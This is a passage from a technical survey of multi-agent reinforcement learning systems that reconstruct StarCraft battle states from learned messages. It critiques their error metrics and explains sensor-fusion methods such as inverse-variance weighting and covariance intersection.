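The maps in BAMS largely avoid the problem because each cell has its own value. The squared error is smallest when that value equals the probability that the cell contains the prey, so a well-trained map would show 0.5 at positions 2 and 10 and nothing between them. But the map can't show how positions depend on each other. If two Roaches are either both at 2 or both at 10, it looks the same as if their positions were independent.

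BEPAL predicts coordinates and movements with squared error, and its pictures may show the effect of averaging. Huang and colleagues draw each teammate's predicted movement as an arrow. The arrows became shorter when an agent had received no new messages, which they interpret as uncertainty. Averaging would also shorten the arrows, since equally likely moves to the left and to the right average to no movement. A person looking at a short arrow can't tell whether the teammate is predicted to stay where it is or its direction is uncertain.

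GlobeDiff replaces the single estimate with a diffusion model. During training, Yang and colleagues add noise to true states and teach a network to remove it. At execution, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in several steps, guided by the agent's recent observations or those its teammates share. Different starting noise can lead to different states. In the corridor, a perfect model would output 2 half the time and 10 the other half. Its expected squared error would be 32, twice that of always answering 6. Ranking the two decoders by squared error would therefore favor the worse one.

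Yang and colleagues tested GlobeDiff in StarCraft after removing enemies' types and health from the observations, because reducing the sight range from 9 to 3 in the standard version lowered the win rate by only 0.03. On the hardest maps, GlobeDiff won more often than the same system with an ordinary network or a variational autoencoder, another kind of generative model. On most maps, neither alternative did much better than agents that didn't estimate the state. The evidence that the estimates are accurate is again mainly visual, with plots of true and inferred states showing similar shapes.

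Each agent in GlobeDiff acts on a single sample, so it can still head for the wrong end of the corridor. Drawing several samples would show that there are two possibilities. *On Diffusion Models for Multi-Agent Partial Observability* (2024) describes another way to detect them. When approximation errors are small, each state consistent with the agent's history is a stable fixed point of the model, meaning that further denoising leaves it unchanged. An agent can be confident in its estimate if its model has only one such point, whereas two would mean that the Roach could be at either end.

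## Predicting the positions of allies and enemies from messages

Most of the systems in the previous section reconstruct the state mainly to help the team learn. Yu and colleagues also want the reconstruction for its own sake, as a common operational picture (COP) of every unit in a StarCraft battle. A year later, *Data-Driven Distributed Common Operational Picture from Heterogenous Platforms using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sur, Raghavan and colleagues, 2024) extended the system and reported separate errors for positions and health. The two papers, which share some researchers, are probably the most direct attempts to read unit positions from learned messages.

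### Egocentric frames

Because SMAC's observations are egocentric, an agent has to convert any position that a teammate reports. Suppose agent A sees an enemy at (3, 0), three cells to its right, and a teammate B at (4, 0). A cliff hides the enemy from B. If B took the coordinates in A's message as its own, it would look three cells to its right. The enemy is really one cell to its left:

$$(3,0)-(4,0)=(-1,0).$$

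This subtraction works only if A's and B's axes point the same way. In SMAC they do, because the agents' axes follow the map. Robots often measure positions relative to the direction they are facing, so B would also need to know the angle between its heading and A's. If B had turned 90 degrees to the left, the same enemy would be at (0, 1) in B's frame.

If B doesn't know where A is, B can't locate the enemy. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with three agents, two of which see each other while the third is out of range. Several arrangements of the three are consistent with everything they observe.

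Agents can work out their relative positions in several ways. With GPS, A could report that it is at (10, 5) on the map, which puts the enemy at (13, 5). B, at (14, 5), can then work out where the enemy is relative to itself. Without GPS, A and B might both see a third unit, C. If C is at (6, 2) from A and (2, 2) from B, then B must be at (4, 0) from A, provided both know that they are looking at the same unit. A can also use its memory of where B was. If B was at (4, 0) when A last saw it and has since reported moving two cells up, it should now be at (4, 2), unless something blocked its way.

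Terrain can also help indicate an agent's position. On the StarCraft map bane_vs_hM, agents do not observe their absolute positions, and a long vertical corridor makes their vertical position hard to infer. To address this, the language model that writes the agents' messages in Bae and colleagues' work added the directions each Baneling can move in and a summary of its last ten moves.

Sending more observations does not necessarily solve the problem. On 1o_10b_vs_1r, Bae and colleagues found that estimates of the Roach's position could remain inaccurate even when every agent received all its teammates' observations. Wang, Zheng and Wu (2026) had the same difficulty in *Latent Telepathy*, where simulated robots send each other compressed camera views. A message might indicate a hazard to the sender's north-east, but the receiver could not locate the hazard without knowing where the sender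 was. Wang and colleagues therefore include the sender's position relative to the receiver with every message.

Even a fully readable message can leave this problem unsolved. Song, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High Semantic Fidelity*, represent each unit, field and value in a StarCraft observation by a long vector. A mathematical operation called circular convolution binds a value to its field and a field to its unit, and the message is the sum of the results. An approximate inverse of the operation, written $\circledast$, recovers a value from the message $m$:

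$$\hat v=\arg\max_v\;\mathrm{sim}\big(e_v,\;m\circledast e_{unit}\circledast e_{field}\big).$$

The decoder removes the unit's vector and the field's vector, then picks the value whose vector $e_v$ is most similar to what remains. It decoded messages of 512 numbers almost perfectly but made many errors on much shorter ones.

One decoded message places a teammate between −0.80 and −0.60 horizontally from the sender. If the observation divides distances by 9, as *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes for SMAC, that interval is 1.8 map units wide. This is fairly precise, but the position is relative to the sender, and the message gives no position for units the sender cannot see.

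Song and colleagues also let a language model control one agent and read its teammates' decoded messages. In their example, the model writes that a teammate sees its agent to the east, but then writes that its agent is west of that teammate. It then moves the agent east to get closer to an ally that it has just placed to the northwest. Song and colleagues present this as evidence that the model can reason from the messages, but the directions it gives contradict each other.

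### How the system builds a picture

The system from Sur and colleagues has to learn the change of frame from data. At each time step, an agent goes through the following stages:

1. An encoder turns the agent's observation and its previous action into a vector $z$.
2. The agent broadcasts $z$ together with a second vector, $z_s$, which summarises what it has learned from its teammates.
3. At the next step, each receiver combines all the vectors it has received, using cross-attention, into a new $z_s$.
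4. A recurrent network uses the new $z_s$ to update a memory $h_s$ of 64 numbers.
5. A decoder turns $h_s$ into an estimate of every unit's position, health and other attributes, centred on the receiver. The policy also uses $h_s$ to choose an action.

The second vector lets information travel further than one agent's communication range. Suppose A can reach only B, and B can reach C. If B sent only its own observation, C would never learn what A sees. B therefore merges what it receives into one vector of fixed size, because if agents forwarded each message separately, the number of messages could grow exponentially in a branching network. Sur and colleagues intend $z$ to reduce errors about units the sender can see, and $z_s$ to reduce errors about enemies it cannot see.

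If $c$ contains the received observation vectors and $c^s$ the received summaries, the cross-attention step is

$$z_s\propto\operatorname{softmax}(QK^{\top})V,\qquad Q=W_qc,\quad K=W_kc^s,\quad V=W_vc^s .$$

The matrices $W_q$, $W_k$ and $W_v$ are learned. The observation vectors determine how much weight each summary gets, so a summary from an agent near the enemy can get more weight than a summary from an agent looking at empty ground. Agents can repeat the exchange several times within one time step.

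The training target forces the network to learn an equivalent of subtracting one position from another, although no part of the network does this explicitly. During training, the simulator produces each agent's target by centring the true state on that agent. In the earlier example, B's decoder should output (−1, 0) for the enemy, so copying (3, 0) from A would give a squared error of 16. Training reduces such errors on the positions it encounters, but unlike explicit subtraction, the learned conversion may fail on unfamiliar ones.

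The earlier system from Yu and colleagues also sends two vectors, but it uses self-attention to combine them. It assembles the final picture from two decoded estimates. For units within an agent's visual range, it uses the agent's reconstructed observation $o'$. For all others, it uses the state $s'$ decoded from memory:

$$\hat s=v\,o'+(1-v)\,s',$$

where $v$ is 1 within visual range and 0 outside it. This prevents a mistaken message from overriding what an agent can see for itself. The part of the picture that depends on communication is therefore the part outside the agent's view.

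### The training losses

Yu and colleagues train their system on the sum of three losses:

$$L=L_{RL}+L_{lop}+L_{cop}.$$

The three losses are QMIX's usual reinforcement learning loss, the error in reconstructing each agent's observation (called its local operating picture), and the error in reconstructing the egocentric state. Both reconstruction losses are mean squared errors over agents and time steps.

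Sur and colleagues keep these three parts and add two more. One is the error in reconstructing the sender's previous action, which matters because a teammate's moves help to keep track of its position. The other is a penalty for hallucination, which here means showing a dead unit as alive:

$$L_{hall}=\lambda_h(1-H)(H-H_{cop})^2,\qquad\lambda_h=3 .$$

$H$ is the unit's true health and $H_{cop}$ is its health in the predicted picture, both as fractions of full health. If a dead unit is predicted to have a health of 0.4, the penalty is $3\times1\times0.4^2=0.48$. If a unit at half health is predicted to have 0.9, the error is the same size but the penalty is only 0.24.

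The penalty is always zero for a unit at full health, even if the picture shows it as dead. It therefore discourages showing dead units as alive, but only the ordinary reconstruction loss discourages showing healthy units as dead. An operator would need to know about both mistakes, since overlooking a live enemy could be worse than tracking a dead one.

### Accuracy by scenario

Sur and colleagues trained their system without GPS on two SMAC maps, 1o_10b_vs_1r and 3s_vs_5z, and on TigerClaw, a StarCraft version of a combat scenario that US Army experts designed. In TigerClaw, five friendly units face six enemies on terrain with only four places to cross a dry riverbed.

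In all three scenarios, the mean squared error after training was below 0.05 for positions and about 0.1 for health. The errors developed differently during training, and Sur and colleagues' example pictures vary in quality.

| Scenario | Error during training | Example picture |
|---|---|---|
| 1o_10b_vs_1r | Fell steadily | The Roach is in the right place |
| 3s_vs_5z | Rose, but remained low | Agents in the far west have the positions of enemies in the far east |
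| TigerClaw | Fell steadily | Friendly units are in the right place, but enemies beyond visual range are not |

Sur and colleagues think the error rose on 3s_vs_5z because training gave up some accuracy to improve the policy, which has to learn when to attack and retreat. On the other two maps, winning depends on locating the enemy, so the two goals do not conflict. Alternatively, the battles may have become harder to predict, because a team that has learned to retreat may survive longer and spread out more, producing arrangements that were rare early in training.

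The TigerClaw example is the most important for judging whether the method could help an operator, because the method fails there on enemies that nobody can see. The average error can hide such failures. Suppose the picture shows the five friendly units and two visible enemies in exactly the right positions, but has a mean squared error of 0.13 for the other four enemies. The average over all eleven units would still be $4\times0.13/11\approx0.047$, below 0.05. Researchers would have to report errors for hidden enemies separately to detect the problem.

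Training with squared error may also make these failures worse. If a hidden enemy could be approaching either of two crossings, the decoder may place it between them, as in the corridor example, and an operator who sent troops there would leave both crossings undefended.

Yu and colleagues tested their pictures on starting positions that differed from those in training. They describe the results as highly accurate on the training maps and in the first two of the three tests. In the third test on 1o_10b_vs_1r, the Overseer starts in the middle of the map, far from the Roach, and may have nothing to report at first. The agents still received the full initial state, including every unit's position, so the lower accuracy suggests that the networks handled unfamiliar arrangements poorly.

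### What "less than 5% error" means

Sur and colleagues summarise their results as less than 5% error. This appears to refer to the mean squared error for positions, since the error for health was about twice the 0.05 that they had set as their goal. A mean squared error of 0.05 also does not mean that positions are typically wrong by 5%. To get a typical error, one has to take the square root:

$$\sqrt{0.05}\approx0.22 .$$

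A mean squared error of 0.05 therefore corresponds to a typical error of about 22% of whatever distance the researchers used to scale the coordinates. A typical error of 5% would require a mean squared error of 0.0025. The mean squared errors for position were below 0.05, so the typical errors may have been smaller than 22%, but the claim alone doesn't show by how much. By the same calculation, the typical error for health was about 32% of a unit's full health.

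Yu and colleagues equate an error of 0.05 with about 6 pixels, where a pixel is the unit of distance on the map. That is two-thirds of an agent's 9-pixel sight range and equal to its default shooting range. A Baneling could use predictions with errors of this size to reach the right part of the map, but an agent that moved to a predicted position could still be out of shooting range of its target.

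The conversion to pixels depends on the scale. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* states that all features are divided by their maximum values. If Yu and colleagues had divided positions by the sight range of 9, an error of 0.05 would be about 2 pixels in each coordinate. Their figure of 6 pixels implies a scale of about 27 pixels if it refers to one coordinate, or 19 if it refers to the straight-line distance. A larger scale makes sense because the picture covers the whole map, but Yu and colleagues do not show their calculation.

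These errors can also be compared with that of a decoder that has no information. If a unit is equally likely to be anywhere along a map of width 1, always placing it in the middle gives a mean squared error of $1/12$, or about 0.083. Egocentric positions are harder to guess because they depend on where both units are. If both are placed independently and at random, always answering 0 gives an error of $1/6$, or about 0.167. An error of 0.05 is better than either, but the improvement is smaller than "less than 5%" suggests. Neither paper reports the real baselines, which would depend on where units usually start and move.

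### Dead units that remain in the picture

Both groups found that units often stay in the picture for a few time steps after they die. In one TigerClaw example from Sur and colleagues, the picture shows four enemies, two of which are already dead, and omits another that is still alive.

SMAC's observations make this mistake likely. An agent can see another unit only if that unit is alive and within sight range. According to *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, agents therefore cannot distinguish a dead teammate from one that is far away. Sur and colleagues represent both dead and out-of-range units with zeros. Messages are ambiguous in the same way, because a receiver also gets zeros when a sender is out of range or something blocks the channel.

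Keeping a unit in the picture after it disappears is often right. If an enemy walks behind a cliff, a useful memory should retain its last known position. But if the enemy died at that moment, the retained position is a hallucination. The system can remove the unit only when other evidence accumulates, such as a report from a teammate that watched the fight or the unit's absence from places where agents would expect to see it.

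Yu and colleagues found no hallucinations within an agent's field of view on 1o_10b_vs_1r, which they credit to the loss that keeps the picture consistent with local observations. Using the agent's own reconstructed observation for everything in view should also help. The result shows that agents can reproduce what they see, but it is little evidence of how accurate their messages are. The hallucinations outside the field of view were mostly of dead units and faded after a few steps.

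Sur and colleagues measure hallucination as the average error in predicted health over dead units. The penalty reduced this error substantially in their tests, and a weight of 3 did so without lowering the win rate. The measure excludes live units missing from the picture, so it can't show whether the penalty made the system more likely to overlook a living enemy.

### Whether the picture comes from the messages

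Predicted positions can be accurate even if the messages contribute little, because each agent also has its own observations and memory and may have learned where units usually start. In these two systems, it can also have the initial state.

Yu and colleagues assume that every agent knows the initial state, and use it to initialize the recurrent memory. Their system then updates the picture during the battle. Sur and colleagues make the initial state optional and suggest that reconnaissance could supply it. They say it can make pictures much more accurate, especially for enemies that no friendly unit can see, but they do not report errors with and without it.

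The initial state can replace messages entirely if the enemy does not move. Suppose the initial state places the Roach at (12, 5) relative to a Baneling. After moving two cells right and one cell up, the Baneling can place the Roach at (10, 4) without any messages. The initial state also gives the agents' positions relative to one another, which lets them convert between their coordinate frames. From then on, they only have to track each other's movements.

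Yu and colleagues disabled all messages during test battles to measure how much their agents relied on communication. In one test on 3s_vs_5z, where the enemies chase the agents around the map, the win rate fell by about 20%. Disabling messages made little difference on the other maps. Yu and colleagues say this is because the enemy is mostly stationary there, so the initial state already contains most of what the agents need.

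Wang and colleagues designed the map 1o_10b_vs_1r to require communication, but giving the team the initial state largely removes that requirement. Sur and colleagues found that a team with the initial state and no messages won 99% of its battles on this map, as many as the team with the decoded picture. Accurately predicting the Roach's position on this map is therefore weak evidence that the system gets the position from the Overseer's messages.

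Lowe and colleagues' warning about all-zero messages is less of a concern in this test than in others, because agents that are out of range already receive nothing from each other. The bigger problem is that the test measured wins instead of how accurately agents predicted positions, and accuracy alone doesn't determine whether a team wins. In Sur and colleagues' system, the win rate on 1o_10b_vs_1r depended heavily on how many times agents exchanged messages per step, which suggests that their policies used the messages. But neither paper reports how the error in predicted enemy positions changes when the messages are removed.

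Messages can also contain information that a team's wins don't reveal. In a simulated arena, Wang, Zheng and Wu placed an obstacle in one of two corridors, where a stationary scout could see it but a second robot, the navigator, could not. They first gave the navigator a perfect signal showing which corridor was blocked. It still chose correctly only about half the time, because training with small random movements almost never led it to try the other corridor. After they changed the training so that the navigator chose a corridor in a single decision, it used the scout's compressed camera view to avoid the obstacle in 99.7% of episodes.

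The final experiment is a better test of whether messages supply the information. The navigator did no better than chance when messages contained only the scout's position or planned path, or when the camera message was corrupted. Every message had the same length and delay and included the scout's relative position, so the intact camera message's advantage must come from what the scout saw. But the navigator only needed to know which of two corridors was blocked, which is far less information than a map of eleven or twelve units.

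Bae and colleagues come closer to the necessary test on 1o_10b_vs_1r. They also use the decoder that finds gaps in their messages to estimate the state with the messages replaced by zeros. They count a coordinate as recovered if its squared error is at most 0.05. Coordinates run from 0 to 1, so a recovered coordinate can be off by up to 22% of the map's width.

| Overseer's coordinate | Recovered with messages | Recovered without messages |
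|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 56% to 65% | 39% to 52% |
| Vertical | 97% to 98% | 37% to 39% |

The ranges cover the Banelings in the example, which used the first version of the messages. The messages clearly made a large difference for the vertical coordinate. But the decoder was trained only with messages, so it may have done worse when given zeros instead than a decoder trained without messages would have. The horizontal result also shows how much an agent can recover without communication when the threshold is lenient.

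For the COP systems, researchers could combine the strengths of these tests by training the system without the initial state, removing or exchanging messages, and measuring the position error only for units that the receiver has never seen. If the Overseer's message from a battle where the Roach was in the north moved the decoded Roach to the north, the picture would depend on the message. The Overseer would have to be in the same position in both battles, since otherwise the change could come from the frame.

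### Use by people

Both papers describe the picture as readable by human operators. Sur and colleagues also propose that operators could send their own observations using the same encoder as the agents, but they then treat every participant as an autonomous unit. Neither paper tests whether a person can use the picture to notice a problem or make a better decision.

An operator would also face the frame problem, because a picture decoded by one agent shows where units are relative to that agent. To draw it on an ordinary map, the operator needs the real position of at least one unit, which may be unavailable when GPS is jammed. In the simulations, the true state can supply that position. Sur and colleagues draw their example pictures next to the true state, which lets readers see the errors, but an operator in the field would not have the true state to compare against.

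Another reason Sur and colleagues give for sending learned vectors is that an enemy could not easily interpret them. Friendly operators are supposed to be able to read the same vectors, so keeping the messages secret depends on keeping the decoder from the enemy. Even that may not be enough if the enemy can record both the messages and the agents' movements, since Cope and McBurney decoded simple messages from such records without the original decoder.

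## Combining the agents' predictions into one picture

In Sur and colleagues' system, each agent forms its own picture of the battle, so a team of eleven produces eleven pictures. Inside each agent, a network merges the incoming messages before the decoder turns them into positions. Outside the agents, an observer, such as the program behind an operator's display, merges the finished pictures into one COP. Engineers who track aircraft and vehicles with several sensors have studied this kind of fusion for decades, and much of their theory also helps explain what can go wrong inside the networks.

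### Merging messages inside an agent

Many systems, such as TarMAC, merge messages with attention, averaging them with weights given by the softmax of the receiver's scores. Suppose a Baneling receives three messages and gives the Overseer's message a score of 2 and the other two a score of 0. The weights are proportional to $e^2\approx7.4$, 1 and 1, so the Overseer's message gets 79% of the weight. With ten uninformative messages instead of two, the same scores would give it only 42%. In a larger team, the network therefore has to score the important message further above the rest to give it the same weight.

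Training adjusts these weights to reduce error, so they don't measure how accurate each message is. The average also doesn't reflect how many agents agree. If every message a Baneling receives is identical, the merged vector is the same whether it receives one message or five.

*Decentralized Consensus Inference-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Constrained UAV Pursuit-Evasion Game* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses attention in simulated drones that must cover several target areas while evading a pursuer. Each drone combines its last message with its new observation. It attaches a learned encoding of distance to every message, so the network can weight near and distant neighbours differently. The merged vector becomes the drone's next message, and another network uses it to estimate global information, such as every drone's position and velocity. Only the error in this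 estimate trains the merging network, while the reward trains the policy that acts on the result.

Xiang and colleagues describe this as establishing consensus, because all the drones are estimating the same true state. Accurate estimates would agree, but the training target can't make a drone's estimate accurate when no neighbour in range has the information it lacks.

### Several rounds of messages per step

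Relaying a report from agent to agent takes time. Suppose the Overseer can message Baneling 1, which can message Baneling 2, which can message Baneling 3. If the agents exchange messages once per time step, the Roach's position takes three steps to reach Baneling 3. If they exchange messages three times per step, it arrives within one step. Sur and colleagues compared the two settings.

| Rounds per step | 1o_10b_vs_1r | 3s_vs_5z | TigerClaw |
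|---|---|---|---|
| One | 33% | 98% | 85% |
| Three | 97% | 93% | 87% |

The large gain is on the scouting map, where one agent has information that the other ten need. On 3s_vs_5z, there are only three Stalkers, so any two that are connected are at most two links apart. Each can also see the Zealots attacking it, so extra rounds can add little. In the same paper, a QMIX team without messages won every battle on 3s_vs_5z and 88% on TigerClaw, so neither map leaves much room for communication to raise the win rate.

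Slow delivery probably doesn't explain the whole gain on the scouting map, because the QMIX team without messages won 47% of its battles there, more than the team with one round. Perhaps training with one round taught the agents to rely on a picture in which the Roach was often missing. Sur and colleagues give one figure for each setting and no spread across training runs, so an unlucky run could also explain part of this difference, and part of the drop from 98% to 93%.

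More rounds also give information more chances to return to the agent that sent it. In the second round, Baneling 1 can send the Overseer a summary that includes the Overseer's own report, with nothing to mark that part as information the Overseer already has.

### Averaging finished pictures

To draw a COP for human readers, Sur and colleagues average the position that each agent predicts for a unit. For $n$ agents with predictions $x_1,\dots,x_n$ in a common frame, the combined position is

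$$\bar x=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_i .$$

The average works well if all the agents are about equally accurate and their errors are independent, because the errors partly cancel. It works badly when one agent has much more information than the others. If the Overseer correctly predicts that the Roach is at 10 along one axis of the map, and ten Banelings that have received no messages all predict 20, the average is 19.1.

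The standard remedy is to weight each estimate by the inverse of its variance, which is the average squared error it is expected to have. Suppose agent A estimates 10 with variance 1, and agent B estimates 14 with variance 4. If A gets weight $w$ and B gets $1-w$, and their errors are independent, the variance of the combined estimate is

$$w^2\cdot1+(1-w)^2\cdot4 .$$

This is smallest at $w=0.8$. The combined estimate is then $0.8\times10+0.2\times14=10.8$, with a variance of 0.8. A plain average would give 12 with a variance of 1.25, which is worse than using A's estimate alone. For any two independent estimates, with variances $P_1$ and $P_2$, the rule is

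$$\frac1P=\frac1{P_1}+\frac1{P_2},\qquad x=P\left(\frac{x_1}{P_1}+\frac{x_2}{P_2}\right).$$

The inverse of a variance acts as an amount of information, and independent estimates add theirs together.

The COP decoder outputs a position without a variance, so an observer can't apply this rule directly to its predictions. Researchers could estimate the variances in the simulator by measuring the decoder's typical error separately for units the agent can see, units it has recently lost sight of and units it has never seen. They could then use those estimates in later battles, though the estimates would be too small if those battles were harder than the simulated ones.

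### Averaging or multiplying probability maps

A single position and variance can't describe a Roach that could be at either end of a corridor. Systems such as BAMS instead output a map with a value for every cell. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (Koliander, El-Laham and colleagues, 2022) reviews the ways to combine such descriptions and concludes that none is best for every purpose. The two basic choices are to average the maps cell by cell or to multiply them and rescale the result so that it adds to 1.

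Suppose the Roach is at first equally likely to be in the north, the middle or the south. A has searched the south and B has searched the north, and neither has found it.

| Map | North | Middle | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Agent B | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Product, rescaled | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Multiplying the agents' predictions leaves only the middle, which neither agent could have worked out alone. Averaging them leaves half the probability in places that one of the agents has already ruled out. But if A overlooked a Roach in the south, the product gives the correct location a probability of zero, and no later agreement among other agents can raise it. The average still gives the south a probability of 0.25.

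Koliander and colleagues report the same trade-off in systems that track several targets. The geometric average, a weighted form of multiplication, is more sensitive to missed detections, while the ordinary average is more sensitive to false alarms.

Multiplication also requires care with what the agents believed beforehand. Suppose the Roach starts in the north in 80% of training battles, and two agents that have seen nothing both report 80% north and 20% south. Multiplying gives $0.64$ and $0.04$, or 94% north after rescaling, although nobody has seen anything. The correct rule for $K$ agents with independent observations divides out the extra copies of the shared starting belief $q_0$:

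$$q(s)\propto q_0(s)^{1-K}\prod_{k=1}^K q_k(s).$$

Here this gives $0.64/0.8=0.8$ and $0.04/0.2=0.2$, so the answer stays at 80%. "Independent" means that once the true state is known, knowing one agent's observation doesn't help predict another's. Agents trained together are likely to share a starting belief, because their decoders have learned where units usually are. Nobody writes this belief down, so an observer would have to estimate it before dividing it out, for example from the decoders' outputs when they receive no useful input.

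### Counting the same evidence twice

Inverse-variance weighting and multiplication both count each estimate as independent evidence, but agents that exchange messages are rarely independent. Suppose A estimates the Roach's position as 10 with variance 1, and B, which has seen nothing, repeats A's estimate. An observer who treats the two as independent gets 10 with a variance of $1/(1+1)=0.5$, even though B has added no evidence. If all ten Banelings relay the Overseer's estimate, which also has variance 1, the calculated variance for the eleven reports falls to $1/11$, or about 0.09, while the real variance is still 1.

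The full formula for the variance of a weighted average includes the covariance $P_{12}$, which measures how far the two errors move together:

$$w^2P_1+(1-w)^2P_2+2w(1-w)P_{12}.$$

With independent errors, $P_{12}=0$. For a relayed estimate, $P_1=P_2=P_{12}=1$, and the expression equals $(w+1-w)^2=1$ for any choice of weights.

Double counting is harder to notice when the agent relaying an estimate adds its own information. In the earlier example, A's estimate is 10 with variance 1 and B's is 14 with variance 4. B receives A's estimate and correctly combines it with its own to get 10.8 with variance 0.8. When B sends this result back, A combines it with its original 10 as if the two were independent, and gets 10.4 with a stated variance of 0.44. A should instead adopt B's result unchanged, because it already includes all of A's information. If A could identify this overlap, it could subtract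 the shared information: $1/1+1/0.8-1/1=1/0.8$.

*A Quarter Century of Covariance Intersection* (Forsling, Noack and Hendeby, 2024) lists three sources of correlated errors: shared information, interference between sensors, and unpredictable changes in the target itself. Changes in the target can make errors correlated even if the agents never communicate. Suppose A and B start with independent estimates of variance 1 and both assume that the Roach is standing still. If it then moves by a random amount with variance 1, the movement adds the same error to both estimates. Each now has a variance of 2, and their average has a variance of 1.5, but the rule for independent estimates gives 1. Over several steps, the effects of the different sources mix, so an agent can no longer correct for them by subtracting the information it once shared.

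Forsling and colleagues show the consequences in a simulated road junction, where a car and a truck both track a van, exchange their estimates and merge them. When the car and truck ignored the correlations, the merged estimate was fairly good at first but became overconfident. They then gave too little weight to new measurements, and when the van turned left, the estimated path overshot the turn. This was a single example, although Forsling and colleagues describe the result as typical.

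### Covariance intersection

In a large network, agents usually cannot track every route that information has taken, so they don't know $P_{12}$. Covariance intersection, a method Julier and Uhlmann introduced in 1997 for this case, gives a variance that is never too small, whatever $P_{12}$ is.

The method chooses a number $\omega$ between 0 and 1, increases the two variances to $P_1/\omega$ and $P_2/(1-\omega)$, and then combines the estimates as if they were independent:

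$$\frac1P=\frac{\omega}{P_1}+\frac{1-\omega}{P_2},\qquad x=P\left(\omega\frac{x_1}{P_1}+(1-\omega)\frac{x_2}{P_2}\right).$$

For a single coordinate, the proof that $P$ is large enough takes a few lines. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be the errors of the two estimates. The combined estimate has the error

$$e=\omega\frac{P}{P_1}e_1+(1-\omega)\frac{P}{P_2}e_2 ,$$

which is a weighted average of two quantities. The square of a weighted average is never larger than the weighted average of the squares, so

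$$e^2\leq\omega\frac{P^2}{P_1^2}e_1^2+(1-\omega)\frac{P^2}{P_2^2}e_2^2 .$$

On average, $e_1^2$ is $P_1$ and $e_2^2$ is $P_2$. The right-hand side therefore averages

$$P^2\left(\frac{\omega}{P_1}+\frac{1-\omega}{P_2}\right)=P .$$

The argument does not depend on the covariance, so the result holds for independent estimates, exact copies and anything in between. Forsling and colleagues prove the corresponding result for positions with several coordinates, where matrices replace the variances.

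Any $\omega$ is safe, and users normally choose the one that makes $P$ smallest. When B relays A's estimate, both variances are 1, so $1/P=\omega+(1-\omega)=1$ and the variance correctly stays at 1. The next table compares the methods on all the examples so far.

| Situation | Best possible variance | Stated variance, assuming independence | Stated variance, covariance intersection |
|---|---|---|---|
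| Independent estimates, variances 1 and 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 |
| B relays A's estimate | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| B returns A's estimate merged with its own | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.8 |
| The Roach moves unexpectedly | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |

Covariance intersection is cautious, so it can discard useful evidence. In the first row, $P$ is smallest at $\omega=1$, which keeps A's estimate of 10 and discards B's, although B has independent evidence. With a single coordinate, the method can't do better than the more accurate of the two estimates. If the more accurate agent keeps changing, the combined position can jump back and forth between the two agents' estimates.

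The method is more useful when the agents are uncertain in different directions. Suppose A's estimate has a variance of 1 horizontally and 9 vertically, and B's has 9 horizontally and 1 vertically. Covariance intersection gives 1.8 in each direction, for a total of 3.6, compared with 10 for either agent alone. If the estimates were known to be independent, the variance would be 0.9 in each direction. Each agent's uncertainty forms an ellipse on the map, and the ellipse for the combined estimate encloses the intersection of the two, which gives the method its name.

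In *Minimum Covariance Bounds for the Fusion under Unknown Correlations*, Reinhardt, Noack and colleagues prove that covariance intersection gives the tightest possible bound for two estimates when nothing is known about their correlation. With three or more estimates, it is still safe but may not give the tightest bound. In an example from Forsling and colleagues, merging three estimates at once gave a total variance of 7.89, compared with 8.41 when they were merged one after another. An observer who receives eleven pictures should therefore merge them all at once.

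The combined estimate can be less cautious when it is partly known how the agents' errors are correlated. Split covariance intersection divides each agent's error into a part that is certainly independent and a part that may be shared, and increases the variance of only the second part. In the example of the moving Roach, each variance of 2 consists of 1 from the agent's own earlier error, which is independent, and 1 from the movement, which is shared. With $\omega=\tfrac12$, each variance becomes $1+1/\tfrac12=3$, and the combined variance is 1.5, which is the correct value.

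### What learned merging lacks

The messages in the COP system are similarly divided into the sender's own observation and a summary of what it has heard. But neither part comes with a variance, and the summary doesn't record where its contents came from. Sur and colleagues let agents include an identity number with their observations, which can only identify the sender of a message, so a receiver still can't tell which information in the summary to subtract.

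Attention doesn't solve this problem by itself. Suppose a Baneling receives A's estimate of 10, a copy of it from B and an independent estimate of 14 from C that is just as accurate as A's. The correct combination is 12, but equal weights would give $(10+10+14)/3=11.3$ because A's estimate is counted twice. Attention merges vectors rather than coordinates, but copies still add extra weight in the same way. The decoder's training error penalises the misplaced position, so the network may learn to discount messages that look like copies, but it isn't guaranteed to do so for arrangements that were rare or absent in training.

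The training error also doesn't penalize overconfidence, since the decoder outputs no measure of confidence. Researchers could at least measure the shift in position by delivering the same message twice in the simulator, under two senders' names, and comparing the decoded positions of the Roach. Sur and colleagues do not report such a test.

Adding covariance intersection after the decoders would protect the observer's merged picture only under certain conditions. Each agent's stated variance must be at least as large as its real one, because the method can't repair an estimate that is already overconfident. The observer must also know which enemy in A's picture corresponds to which in B's. StarCraft decoders avoid that problem because each unit has a fixed place in the output, but a team outside the simulator would have to match the units first. The guarantee covers estimates with a mean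 and a variance. Forsling and colleagues write that researchers have not yet agreed on what a safe combination would mean for more general probability distributions.

The geometric average from the review by Koliander and colleagues is the closest equivalent for maps:

$$q(s)\propto\prod_k q_k(s)^{w_k},\qquad \sum_k w_k=1 .$$

For Gaussian distributions, this method is the same as covariance intersection. When every agent reports the same map, the method leaves it unchanged, so ten relayed copies of the Overseer's map add no confidence. If another agent reports a different map, the copies still outweigh it unless the observer lowers their weights.

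*The Cost of Consensus* (Farr, Cruickshank and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule in simulations of four agents searching a grid for a target. Each agent sends its five most likely cells with their probabilities, and receivers add these to their own maps. A message gets more weight if its sender's map has low entropy, with the probability concentrated in few cells. Covariance intersection inspired the rule, but Farr and colleagues note that the guarantee of covariance intersection does not apply to it. An agent that has become overconfident through double counting gets more influence on the others, and in their simulations repeated merging could lead the whole team to a false belief.

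An observer who can receive every agent's messages could instead ignore the summaries and decode the vectors that encode each agent's own observation, since Sur and colleagues' system can include a decoder for them. The observer could then convert the positions to a common frame and merge them, so that each sighting would count once however many agents had relayed it. The result would contain only what some agent can currently see, so the observer would have to keep its own record of units that have moved out of sight.

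## Disagreement among agents as a measure of uncertainty

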